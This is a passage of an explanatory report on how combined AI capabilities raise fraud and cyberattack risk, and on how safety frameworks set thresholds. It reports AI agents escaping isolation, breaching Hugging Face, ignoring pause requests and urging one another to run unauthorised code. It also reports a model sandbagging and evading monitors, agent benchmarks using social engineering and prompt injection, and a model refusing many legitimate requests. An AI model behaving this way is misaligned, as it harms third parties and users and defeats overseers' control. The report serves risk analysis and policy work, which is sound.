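| *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* | Clicks | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Francia and colleagues | Stated intention to click | 31.9% | 43.0% | Not tested |

The university experiment is the most informative about combining capabilities. Generic emails did about equally well whether a person or a model wrote them, so fluent AI writing added little by itself. Adding automated research raised the click rate by about six percentage points. The experiment didn't include emails that a person wrote from AI research, so it can't show whether the two capabilities had to come from the same system.

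People were still much better at writing personalised emails, but each AI-personalised email cost about $0.03. At the average click rate, 1,000 of them would cost around $30 and produce about 100 clicks. A person would have to research and write more than 400 emails to get that many clicks.

In the smaller experiment, AI did as well as the human experts, but the 101 participants were split into four groups of only about 25, so the true rates could easily differ by 20 points. The university study gives a more precise estimate of the human lead. However, Czybik and colleagues used models that run on local hardware and did not try to find the best one, so they regard their result as a lower bound on what AI could do.

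Stated intentions are a poor measure of how often people click. Across all levels of personalisation in the survey, 36.9% of responses were to open the link, over three times the rate at which university recipients actually clicked on AI-personalised emails. The people and messages differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to asking people what they would do, but the survey clearly doesn't estimate how many workers would fall for a real attack.

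The survey is more useful for explaining why personal details sometimes fail. Accurate references to a colleague or a current project made messages more convincing, while wrong ones showed that the messages were fake. One person rejected an email about lesson plans, explaining, "I don't do lesson plans." A well-written message based on poor research can therefore be less effective than a vague one.

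*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) describes a system that wrote phishing emails using the images and captions in people's public Instagram posts. Seventy recruits rated either these emails or real phishing emails on a five-point scale of suspicion. The AI-written emails averaged 2.75 and the real phishing emails averaged 4.44.

This comparison probably favors the AI emails. The personal details in them came from other people's posts, so the raters couldn't spot mistakes that those people might have noticed. The real emails came from a database of reported phishing, which probably leaves out the messages that fooled everyone. Like the survey, the study measured opinions of emails, so it doesn't show how many people would have clicked.

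### AI agents as targets

Researchers can study a complete fraud without stealing from real people by staging it against an AI agent. Some agents now make payments and handle private information for their users, so a fraudster may be able to deceive the agent without contacting the user. In *SEA*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) built 320 fraud tasks in simulated apps. An AI attacker uses text to pose as someone such as a relative and tries to get the agent to send money or reveal sensitive information.

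Each of the 11 models that He and colleagues tested failed to resist some attacks. On the Chinese-language tasks, attacks succeeded 16.9% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6 and 84.3% of the time against Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. The English results, which do not include GPT-6, ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%. Models were more vulnerable when they had no independent way to check the attacker's story.

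In a second version of the Chinese test, the attacker combined social engineering with *prompt injection*, hiding commands to the agent in the conversation. This raised the success rate against eight of the 11 models. GPT-5.4, for example, went from 18.1% to 68.8%. But the rate against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 35.0% to 15.6%, apparently because the injected commands made the model more cautious. The average financial loss also fell for nine models. Many agreed to a small request before the attacker had worked up to a larger one. Adding a second technique can therefore make the first less effective, and whether it helps can depend on whether the attacker wants more victims or more money.

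The AI attacker also relied heavily on human planning. People designed the attack scripts, spending about an hour on each and consulting anti-fraud specialists. These scripts succeeded 84.3% of the time against Qwen3-8B. When three language models designed their own attacks, the best succeeded only 31.3% of the time. Their plans included requests for unrealistic sums and references to details that didn't exist. These models were older than the ones that now complete week-long software tasks, but the result supports the doubt about whether skill at such tasks carries over to planning a deception.

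*Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 608 tasks in which the attacker can support its story with forged images, documents, websites, apps and videos. The attacker combined several models, with one conducting the conversation and others making the images and videos. Its overall success rate ranged from 7.1% against Claude Opus 5 to 34.5% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

The researchers ran the attack in each of 86 scenarios, both with and without the forged material. The average success rate across seven models rose from 19.9% with text alone to 29.2% with the forgeries. Six of the seven models became more vulnerable, though the attack succeeded in only one more scenario for one of them. If the forgeries would have achieved nothing without the conversation, which seems likely, the whole 9.3-point gain is compositional uplift.

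The gain may be smaller in general. Across all 152 scenarios at the same level of difficulty, attacks with forged material succeeded only 19.9% of the time, so the 86 scenarios in the comparison seem to have been unusually favourable to the attacker.

Checking a claim helps only if the attacker doesn't control the sources being checked. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol received a screenshot and a brochure for a family holiday, along with a fake app and website. The attacker controlled all four, but the model took the fact that they matched as confirmation and paid. Models checked more of the attacker's claims when they were given forged material (65.1%, compared with 54.7% without it), but they still lost money or data more often.

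A model can also resist attacks by refusing too much. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rate but turned down 32.1% of legitimate requests. None of these figures measures how people would respond to the same forgeries. A person might notice that a request from a spouse is strange when an agent would accept it, or might trust a video that an agent would examine more closely.

### Impersonation of US officials

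Reports of real attacks rarely specify exactly what AI did. In May 2025, the FBI warned that people had been impersonating senior US officials since April. They sent text messages and AI-generated voice messages, often to current or former officials and their contacts, and tried to build rapport before taking over personal accounts. They could then use those accounts to reach more officials or to ask for information and money (Vicens, 2025, *Malicious actors use AI to pose as senior US officials, FBI says*).

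According to the FBI, AI supplied the voices. People could have done everything else, including choosing the targets and writing the texts. A recorded message is also easier for AI to produce than a live call, because the recipient can't interrupt with an awkward question. The conversation can then continue in writing, which gives an impostor time to think.

Criminals can combine channels, such as texts and voice messages, without AI. Figueiredo and colleagues noted in 2024 that phishing emails asking people to call a fraudulent number were already widespread. If attacks that combine messages with calls become more common or more successful, we learn about the value of using two channels, but we learn about AI's role only if we also know whether a person or an AI wrote the messages and spoke on the calls.

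The FBI did not immediately say how many people had received the messages. Its December update, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), traced the activity back to 2023 and added that the impostors sometimes requested wire transfers. Without the number of attempts and successes, nobody can tell whether the synthetic voices made the impostors more effective or only saved them the effort of imitating the officials' voices.

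### Intrusions run largely by AI

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and stepped in for a handful of important decisions. Some of the passwords Claude reported finding didn't work.

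The estimate measures AI's share of the labour, not uplift, which is how much AI added to what the attackers could have done without it. A skilled team might have broken into the same organisations without Claude, only more slowly. The few human decisions might also have been the bottleneck. Anthropic could see what its own model did, but it had no similar campaign without AI to compare this one with.

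In the OpenAI incident of July 2026, no human was trying to attack anyone. According to the company's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI staff were testing several models on 898 difficult hacking problems, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Of these problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and agents that were stuck on them looked for answers elsewhere.

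The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions and set up a message board inside another company's software that OpenAI ran on its own systems. Over the following days, they found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, combined several previously unknown software flaws, ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and obtained some private data. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model.

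The intrusion combined skill at attacking computers with persistence over several days and communication between agents on a message board. Some agents looked for flaws while others searched for login details or coordinated the group. OpenAI concludes that sharing discoveries made the agents far more capable than any single agent would have been. That is plausible, since almost all the problems they discussed were ones no model had solved alone. But OpenAI's account doesn't give a success rate for similar agents without the message board, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

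Working together also caused problems. Some agents blocked others' work and ignored requests to pause. In one exchange, an agent recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and stopped. A second agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. OpenAI uses this exchange to show that agents didn't consistently distrust goals from other agents. A group of agents can therefore have dangerous propensities that tests of a single agent would miss.

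Human mistakes contributed. OpenAI's staff had reduced the safeguards. A team noticed some of the agents' messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to an outage in July did not understand how significant those messages were. They restored the affected software, tests resumed, and the agents rebuilt their board.

Hugging Face detected and contained the attack before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent by OpenAI. The agents gained nothing from the intrusion because it didn't improve their test scores.

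This is the best real evidence that hacking and long planning can work together without human direction. It provides little evidence about multimodal fraud, because the agents broke in through software flaws and exposed login details and didn't need a voice or a face.

### The Binance theft

The theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 had more of the stages of a multimodal attack. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) carries a Reuters account of the company's findings:

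- In June, an employee downloaded a tampered software tool. Binance later replaced the computer and changed the login details.
- In September, a software engineer interviewed for a job that didn't exist, including a video meeting with the supposed chief executive, and then downloaded malicious code.
- On October 20, the attackers used a compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two other developers' systems.
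- On October 29, they began moving cryptocurrency out of Binance's wallets. One set of transfers took four minutes.

The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) also lists the interview, the tampered tool and the AI tool as the main steps. The only AI in this sequence belonged to Binance. The attackers planned for months, invented an employer and won an engineer's trust, all of which people can do without AI. The "chief executive" could have been an actor, because the engineer had no real person to compare him with.

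The theft doesn't show that AI can run such an attack from start to finish, because every step except the use of the internal tool could have happened without AI. A language model could still have helped with the recruiter's messages or the malicious code without leaving an obvious trace.

The internal tool still matters because it let attackers who already had a foothold reach further into the company. Since this affordance was on the victim's side, a test of the attackers' own AI models would have missed it. But attackers have moved between computers on a network for decades without such tools. To know how much this one contributed, Binance would have to establish whether the attackers could have reached the developers' systems from the same compromised computer without it.

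### The missing comparison

Each of these incidents lacks a comparison with a similar attack that didn't use AI. A well-planned experiment can create that comparison by removing one capability at a time, but investigators have to find it among attacks that have already happened. Their sample is also biased, because a victim may notice a cloned voice but never learn that a model wrote the emails, and an AI company can see how criminals used its own model but not what they did with other tools.

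Data on failed attacks would help show whether AI makes attacks more effective. Binance says it stopped 57 suspected threats linked to North Korea in 2026. If it recorded which stages of each attempt used AI and where the attempt failed, researchers could check whether AI-assisted attempts got further than the others. They would still have to account for the attackers' skill, because the groups that adopt AI first may also be the most capable.

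Scam compounds could provide a better comparison because they ran the same romance frauds with human workers before they adopted language models. A compound's records could show whether a translation model, a chatbot and deepfake video had separate effects, if they included how many people each worker contacted, how many paid, and when the compound introduced each tool. If police recovered such records from several compounds that adopted the tools in different orders, the records could begin to show whether the tools worked better together.

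## How do safety frameworks and laws treat combinations?

The largest AI developers mostly set their safety rules one area at a time. They pick a few areas, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, set a capability threshold for each, and promise safeguards for any model that reaches one. A few rules cover two or more capabilities together, but nearly all of those concern a model escaping human control. They contain much less about a criminal who uses a cloned voice, a persuasive model and some hacking skill in the same fraud.

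Developers publish these rules as *safety frameworks*. Many stem from a May 2024 summit in Seoul, where 16 companies agreed to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the agreement let companies base their thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use a model. Companies have relied mainly on capabilities, which are an imperfect proxy for risk.

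### One threshold per area

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a typical example, tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of danger, so the safeguards must be in place during development too.

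These thresholds can affect both training and release. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training after finding that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September with stricter isolation and monitoring. Its *Safety overview* (2026) confirms the Critical rating and says the model can find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access." The rating therefore already reflects some affordances.

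OpenAI tracks a capability area only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even $100 billion is about 775 times the sum in the alleged executive-impersonation fraud and 16 times the Binance theft, so fraud of this kind is too small to qualify, however many capabilities it combines.

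OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025 because it didn't meet these tests. It now handles persuasion by setting usage rules and investigating misuse of its products. That decision is reasonable for persuasion by itself, but persuasion might also remove the bottleneck in a much larger attack, for example by getting a power company's employee to reveal a password. None of the five tests directly measures what an excluded capability adds to a tracked one.

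### Where OpenAI's framework mentions combinations

OpenAI does assess combinations within a single area. Its tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from the first idea to release. A model can reach the High level in cybersecurity by automating complete operations against reasonably well-protected targets, which requires planning as well as hacking.

The cybersecurity entry contains the clearest link between areas. "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability," a model able to bypass OpenAI's technical controls "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks." This wording describes the danger but isn't part of the threshold, so a model with long-range autonomy needs just as much hacking skill to reach the High level as a model without it.

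OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed." Persuasion therefore returns to the framework as part of another capability. Long-range autonomy is only a "research category", which means OpenAI studies it but sets no threshold for it. If a model with this ability also reaches High or Critical in a tracked area, the suggested response is a report on safeguards against misalignment, in which the model itself pursues harmful ends. This is close to a rule for a combination, but it wouldn't apply when a criminal directs each step.

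Another research category excludes combinations by definition. It covers a model's ability to survive, copy itself and acquire resources "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories." This avoids counting the same danger twice. But breaking into computers is one of the most obvious ways for a model to spread, and a model that did so would fall under cybersecurity, where no threshold includes self-replication.

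### Three developers compared

Anthropic's policy originally had a similar structure. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that the first version paired capability levels with required safeguards and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic (2026) announced a major revision in February. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) took effect on July 8 and includes recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and "Risk Reports" with provision for external review.

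The February version had thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, automated research and sabotage. The sabotage threshold combines several conditions, applying to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can to some extent act autonomously and covertly. Because access is part of the definition, a model that is below the threshold in a chat window could cross it when deployed inside a company's network.

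Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework sets separate capability levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Its exploratory approach to misalignment is to check whether a model has enough situational awareness and stealth to undermine human control.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |
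| Persuasion | No threshold | No threshold | Threshold |
| Cyberattack | Threshold | No separate threshold | Threshold |
| Autonomy | Threshold for AI research; wider autonomy under study | Thresholds for AI research and sabotage | Thresholds for AI research; exploratory levels for misalignment |
| Combination in a threshold | None across areas | Access, autonomy and covert action | Situational awareness and stealth |
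| What is assessed | Model with the best available scaffolding; also agents and major new features | Models together with their safeguards | Model with scaffolding |

None of the three has a threshold for imitating a particular person. This affects when OpenAI has to test a product as well as the model inside it, because its rules cover "significant new features" only if they give the product a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. If OpenAI let an existing model make phone calls in a cloned voice, the framework wouldn't require new tests unless the feature might help the model reach a threshold in one of the three tracked areas.

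### The EU Code and Californian law

Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. The Code specifies four risks they must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

The Code requires signatories to consider the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances for each risk. Its list of capabilities includes manipulation, long-horizon planning, using tools and processing several kinds of media. Its list of affordances includes access to tools and interactions with other AI systems. Together, the lists cover almost everything an automated impostor needs. The Code also recognises that risks can compound or set off further harms, and signatories must develop scenarios showing how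 each risk could arise.

But companies still decide separately whether each risk is acceptable. They define tiers mainly by capability and may add other measures, such as propensities or estimates of risk. The Code doesn't require a tier that a model could reach through moderate ability in two areas.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how much discretion this leaves. OpenAI published it in May 2026 to meet the EU and Californian rules, but still calls its Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The newer framework has three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI thinks it may be able to address better by monitoring products after release. The definition of manipulation also focuses on elections and public opinion, so it doesn't clearly cover a model that persuades one employee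 to make a payment.

Monitoring is a sensible way to catch some fraud, because a request that looks harmless in a test may look suspicious alongside a user's other requests. But OpenAI can monitor only its own products, so it would miss any voice cloning done with another company's software.

This document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. A theft as large as Binance's would meet this threshold if a model had materially contributed to it. The alleged $129 million fraud would still be too small.

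The classification of a fraud also depends on who directs it. Loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would be theft or extortion if a person did it, so an AI agent that deceived an employee and stole money on its own initiative could fall into this category. If a criminal told the same agent to make the same call, the fraud might not fit any of the four categories unless it also involved a cyberattack.

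The loss-of-control tiers also show that a threshold for a combination of capabilities isn't necessarily stricter. The second tier requires a model to roughly match a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and to reliably evade detection. Read literally, this definition leaves a model that does only one of these in the first tier. In OpenAI's adversarial tests, GPT-6 Astra, which can handle week-long tasks, could deliberately underperform without being caught and could "sometimes" evade internal monitors during sabotage tasks. It is unclear whether this counts as reliable evasion. The more conditions a threshold has, the longer a developer can argue that a model hasn't met all of them.

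In California, large developers must publish a framework and can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. Even with a clear definition, a company wouldn't violate its framework by failing to test combinations if it had never promised to test them.

### A model just below two thresholds

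Suppose a developer sets a threshold at a 50% success rate in each of two tests. In one, a model has to persuade an employee to reveal login details. In the other, it starts with those details and has to reach protected files. A real attack requires both steps, and success at one doesn't change the odds at the other.

| Model | Persuasion test | Intrusion test | Reaches a threshold? | Whole attack succeeds |
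|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10% | 10% | No | 1% |
| New model | 45% | 45% | No | 20% |
| Intrusion specialist | 5% | 55% | Yes | 3% |

The new model is about 20 times as likely as the older one to complete the attack, but it doesn't trigger any safeguards. The specialist triggers them, although it is much less likely to complete this attack. The thresholds are still useful, because the specialist is the most dangerous of the three when the attacker already has login details.

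The developer could lower both thresholds to 40%. That would catch the new model, but it would also catch a model that scored 42% for intrusion and 0% for persuasion, which couldn't complete the attack alone. A separate limit for the whole attack, at 10% for example, would distinguish between them.

Adding such limits needn't create an unmanageable number of tests. The Code's four risks form 11 combinations (six pairs, four groups of three and one group of four), and some may not correspond to any credible attack. The harder job is building a realistic test for each of the rest. Methods such as attack-chain models and probabilistic risk assessment can help decide which tests to build first.

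OpenAI's rules allow some discretion over models that fall just short of a threshold. If automated test results stay below the levels that suggest a model has reached a threshold, the company's Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action or order a closer study. Its decisions are supposed to reflect "the totality of available evidence." The governance framework adds safety margins, and OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because it couldn't rule that out.

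A safety margin would help if the new model's intrusion score was close enough to the threshold. But the margin would depend on uncertainty about that one score and wouldn't have to be larger for a model that was also persuasive. Since persuasion has no threshold in either of OpenAI's frameworks, the advisory group would see one score close to a threshold instead of two.

### Proposals that go further

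Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend that developers evaluate "capability interactions, and model interactions" as well as individual capabilities. The first would cover a single model that can both persuade and hack, and the second would cover several models used together. They also warn about general-purpose models combined with smaller, specialised tools, a description that fits a language model paired with voice-cloning software.

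Their other recommendations would help with the two near-misses. They want developers to compare a model with an appropriate baseline to tell a minimal increase in risk from a substantial one. If the older model is the baseline, the success rate of the whole attack rises from 1% to 20%, which is hard to call minimal. They also recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds with enough margin to allow for uncertainty.

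Raman and colleagues deliberately don't set definitive limits, so developers or regulators would still have to decide how much of an increase is too much. The report also focuses mainly on companies that develop general-purpose models, and less on those that build products from them. A small firm that assembles a calling agent from other companies' models may not have a safety framework.

The 2025 framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI starts from attack scenarios instead. It defines each scenario by its deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that enables the harm. In the fraud example, the environment is a company whose staff can approve large payments and take outside calls, the source is a criminal, and the enabling capability could be voice imitation combined with persuasion.

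This approach makes it easier to see why the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. If the company requires a second employee to approve every payment, for example, the same capabilities may no longer be enough to cause harm. Evaluators can also readily include a combination of capabilities in a scenario. But someone has to think of the scenario first, and the laboratory's 2025 test results are still divided into areas such as cyber offence, persuasion and self-replication.

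### How well existing frameworks look for unfamiliar risks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has made the broadest criticism of company frameworks. In December 2025, it scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores are partly due to companies not adopting practices that others already use.

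Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* attributes to their focus on predefined categories. This is the most relevant finding for combinations, because an attack that is partly persuasion and partly hacking is easy to miss if each category has its own team and nobody has to look for dangers that span categories. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without such a limit, it is hard to say whether a 20% success rate for a combined attack is too high.

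These scores measure what companies promised in writing, which may differ from what they do. For example, a company might test combinations thoroughly without having committed to it. The scores also involve some judgement and predate both Anthropic's February revision and OpenAI's governance framework.

### The case for realistic scenario tests

Developers' best reply is that they don't need separate rules for combinations, because a realistic test of a whole attack already covers them. The model has to use whatever mix of skills the task requires, so the result reflects any interaction between those skills. In the example of the two near-misses, evaluators who ran the complete attack would measure the 20% success rate directly, without having to assume that the two steps were independent.

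Results from AISI's hardest cyber range support this, because they separated GPT-6 Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol far more clearly than tests of individual skills had. OpenAI also tested Astra in realistic browsing and office environments, checking for actions such as unauthorised transactions. Other tests covered requests for help with fraud and conversations where the danger came from the wider context.

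But a scenario tests only the capabilities that the model has a reason to use, and AISI's range included nobody for the models to persuade, so it didn't test persuasion. A test of office work may measure a model's propensity to refuse to help with fraud without measuring how often the fraud would succeed if the model agreed.

A scenario can also leave out a combination that nobody expected, such as the teamwork and internet access behind the Hugging Face intrusion. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can argue that a misaligned model is safe because it lacks the autonomy to cause harm or because the surrounding system denies it the necessary access. Both arguments depend on one essential part of a combination being missing, but the intrusion showed that agents can sometimes restore the missing part themselves.

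Finally, developers need rules for acting on test results. A high success rate in a simulated intrusion counts towards OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold, but the same rate in a simulated payment fraud with a cloned voice and no hacking wouldn't count towards any threshold in either of its frameworks. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels. The new version could set limits for whole scenarios as well as for separate areas, so that a model with a 20% success rate in a combined attack would need safeguards even if it was below every individual threshold.

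## How can the risk from several capabilities be estimated as a whole?

A safety rule for whole attacks needs someone to choose the attacks and estimate how much harm each could do. Existing methods are better at choosing attacks than at estimating their harm. The most detailed numerical estimates so far cover nine kinds of cyberattack. For eight of them, a language model simulating human experts estimated AI's effect. The estimates for all nine are based on test scores that measure hacking skill, not persuasion or impersonation.

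### Searching for dangerous pairs

Engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight use *probabilistic risk assessment*, which traces the steps that could lead to an accident and estimates how likely and how severe the outcome would be. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to AI by dividing a system and its surroundings into "aspects": capabilities, areas of expert knowledge, affordances, and the parts of society and nature that the system could affect. Assessors consider each aspect separately and can then ask whether any two together could enable a new route to harm, amplify an existing risk or turn it into a different kind of risk.

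In the fraud example, a cloned voice and fluent conversation could enable a convincing call, long-horizon planning could amplify the danger, and access to the company's internal systems could turn a single theft into months of spying. When assessors find an interaction like this, they write a scenario describing each step from the AI system to the harm, and record their evidence and assumptions.

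The number of combinations to assess grows quickly with the number of aspects. Twenty aspects make 190 pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2) and 1,140 groups of three (20 × 19 × 18 ÷ 6). Wisakanto and colleagues list about 60 aspects, which make roughly 1,800 pairs and 36,000 groups of three. At ten minutes per combination, assessing the pairs would take about 300 hours and the groups of three about 6,000 hours.

Assessors have to choose which combinations of capabilities to examine. For groups of three or more, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend starting from known threats and the assessors' own ideas instead of checking every possibility. In their example, logical reasoning, detailed cybersecurity knowledge and privileged access to a system could together allow sophisticated attack planning that no two of them would.

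To consider pairs, assessors can use ten broad groups of aspects, which make only 45 pairs. In the protocol that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend for standard assessments, assessors do this but also consider the individual aspects within each group. An assessor who only compared groups could miss the risk of multimodal fraud, because "multimodal engagement" is in the same group as "psychosocial navigation", which seems to be the closest entry to persuasion. The assessor would never consider the two as a pair.

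Assessors then place each scenario in one of six severity levels and in a likelihood band, most of which span a factor of ten. A table combines these into a risk level from 0 to 9. Broad bands make sense when nobody can justify a precise probability, but they can hide an interaction. For example, two AI systems together might raise the chance of a $129 million fraud during the assessment period from 3% to 12%. The likelihood moves up a band, but the table gives risk level 4 in both cases. For a theft of $7 billion or more, the same change would raise the risk level from 6 to 7.

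The final report also shows the highest risk level in each group of aspects instead of adding the scenarios together. This prevents many minor risks from diluting a serious one, but a system with 50 moderately dangerous combinations can get the same result as a system with one.

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are subjective and that the examples they provide could narrow assessors' thinking. They report favourable comments from reviewers, but no test of whether assessors who use the method find more of the dangerous combinations than those who don't. At publication, the assessment spreadsheet was an early version in its first user tests.

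### Finding the costly stages

Another approach starts from past attacks. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They chose seven typical attack chains, including phishing, malware and attacks through previously unknown software flaws, and looked for the stages that cost attackers the most, where AI could make the biggest difference. The researchers compare this to measuring inflation, because they want to track the price of a "basket" of typical attacks as models improve.

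To find out which stages of an attack take the most resources, they asked ten security experts at Google to estimate the working days and direct expenses needed to reproduce each stage of 13 major attacks without AI. The attacks included the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total. "Weaponization", which includes developing the malicious software, was a bottleneck in nine attacks and took 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance, or gathering information about the target, was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%.

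These averages can show how savings at two stages combine. Suppose AI cut the cost of each stage by 90%, an invented figure.

| Stage that AI makes 90% cheaper | Extra attacks for the same budget |
|---|---|
| Weaponization | 48% |
| Reconnaissance | 21% |
| Both | 99% |

The joint gain is 30 points larger than the sum of the two separate gains, even though neither saving affects the other. But the cost of the remaining stages limits the joint gain. Even if AI made both stages free, the rest of the attack would still cost 45% of the original amount, so the budget would pay for only 2.2 times as many attacks.

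Cost is an imperfect guide to what limits an attack. Trying to get past the payment check may have cost the fraudsters almost nothing, yet the check stopped the $2.85 million transfer from the New York investment firm. Rodriguez and colleagues also chose attacks for their exceptional impact, so their sample is weak evidence about the stages where attacks usually fail.

A single case can also distort the averages. The final stage, in which attackers steal data or do damage, cost an average of $525,000 across the 13 attacks. Without the SolarWinds espionage campaign, the average was $16,500.

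The last step is to test a model on the stages that take attackers the most resources. In early 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges, succeeding on 40% of those that tested avoiding detection and 6% of those that tested exploiting software flaws. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was much better at exploiting flaws than at avoiding detection. The tests were different, but evaluators can't assume that a stage that was hard for one model will be hard for the next.

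Rodriguez and colleagues want to turn such results into a score for how much a model lowers attackers' costs. They published success rates and a chart of potential savings, but no formula for converting the rates into savings. A 40% success rate could mean a saving much smaller than 40% if an expert has to check every answer, or much larger if the attacker can retry until something works.

Wisakanto and colleagues also use the term "bottleneck analysis", but for a different exercise. Their assessors imagine one aspect at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same. This can identify an important capability, but not the effect of two capabilities improving together.

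### Multiplying actors, attempts, success and damage

SaferAI and its partners went further and estimated expected harm in dollars. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, they multiply four factors:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

Different capabilities can raise different factors. Cheap voice cloning might bring in new fraudsters, automated calls would let each one make more attempts, persuasive conversation could raise the success rate, and better planning could help fraudsters reach companies with more to lose. The numbers in the table are invented, and each factor is raised by half.

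| Factor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud groups | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 30 |
| Probability of success | 3% | 4.5% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| Expected harm per year | $60 million | $304 million |

Raising all four factors by 50% makes expected harm about five times as high, because 1.5⁴ is 5.06. Raising any one factor alone would add $30 million, so adding up four separate results would give an increase of $120 million. The increase when all four rise together is $244 million.

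As in the three-stage fraud, a safeguard prevents more harm when the other factors have risen too. Preventing the rise in any one factor would avoid $101 million of harm in that case, compared with $30 million if the other factors had not risen.

However, the factors may not rise independently. If fraud groups made 50% more calls, employees might become more suspicious, and the success rate could fall. The SaferAI models don't account in detail for changes in how defenders respond.

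To estimate an attack's probability of success, the researchers list its necessary stages and multiply their probabilities. Each probability is conditional on the previous stage succeeding, which allows for some dependence between neighbouring stages. Where an attacker has several ways to complete a stage, the model can treat them as alternatives.

### Human and simulated experts

Nobody has data showing how much a given test score raises the number of ransomware gangs. The researchers therefore used *expert elicitation*, a structured way of collecting estimates from specialists. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached, nine agreed to take part. They studied one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company.

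The estimates depended on two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 flaws from real software. The researchers picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. For each task, the experts considered an AI system that could solve it, then estimated one of the factors in the attack. They gave the figure they thought most likely, set an upper and a lower limit, and rated how sure they were that the real figure fell between the two. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert made 50 estimates. They then discussed their reasoning in a workshop and estimated everything again.

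Even specialists had difficulty making these estimates. One gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

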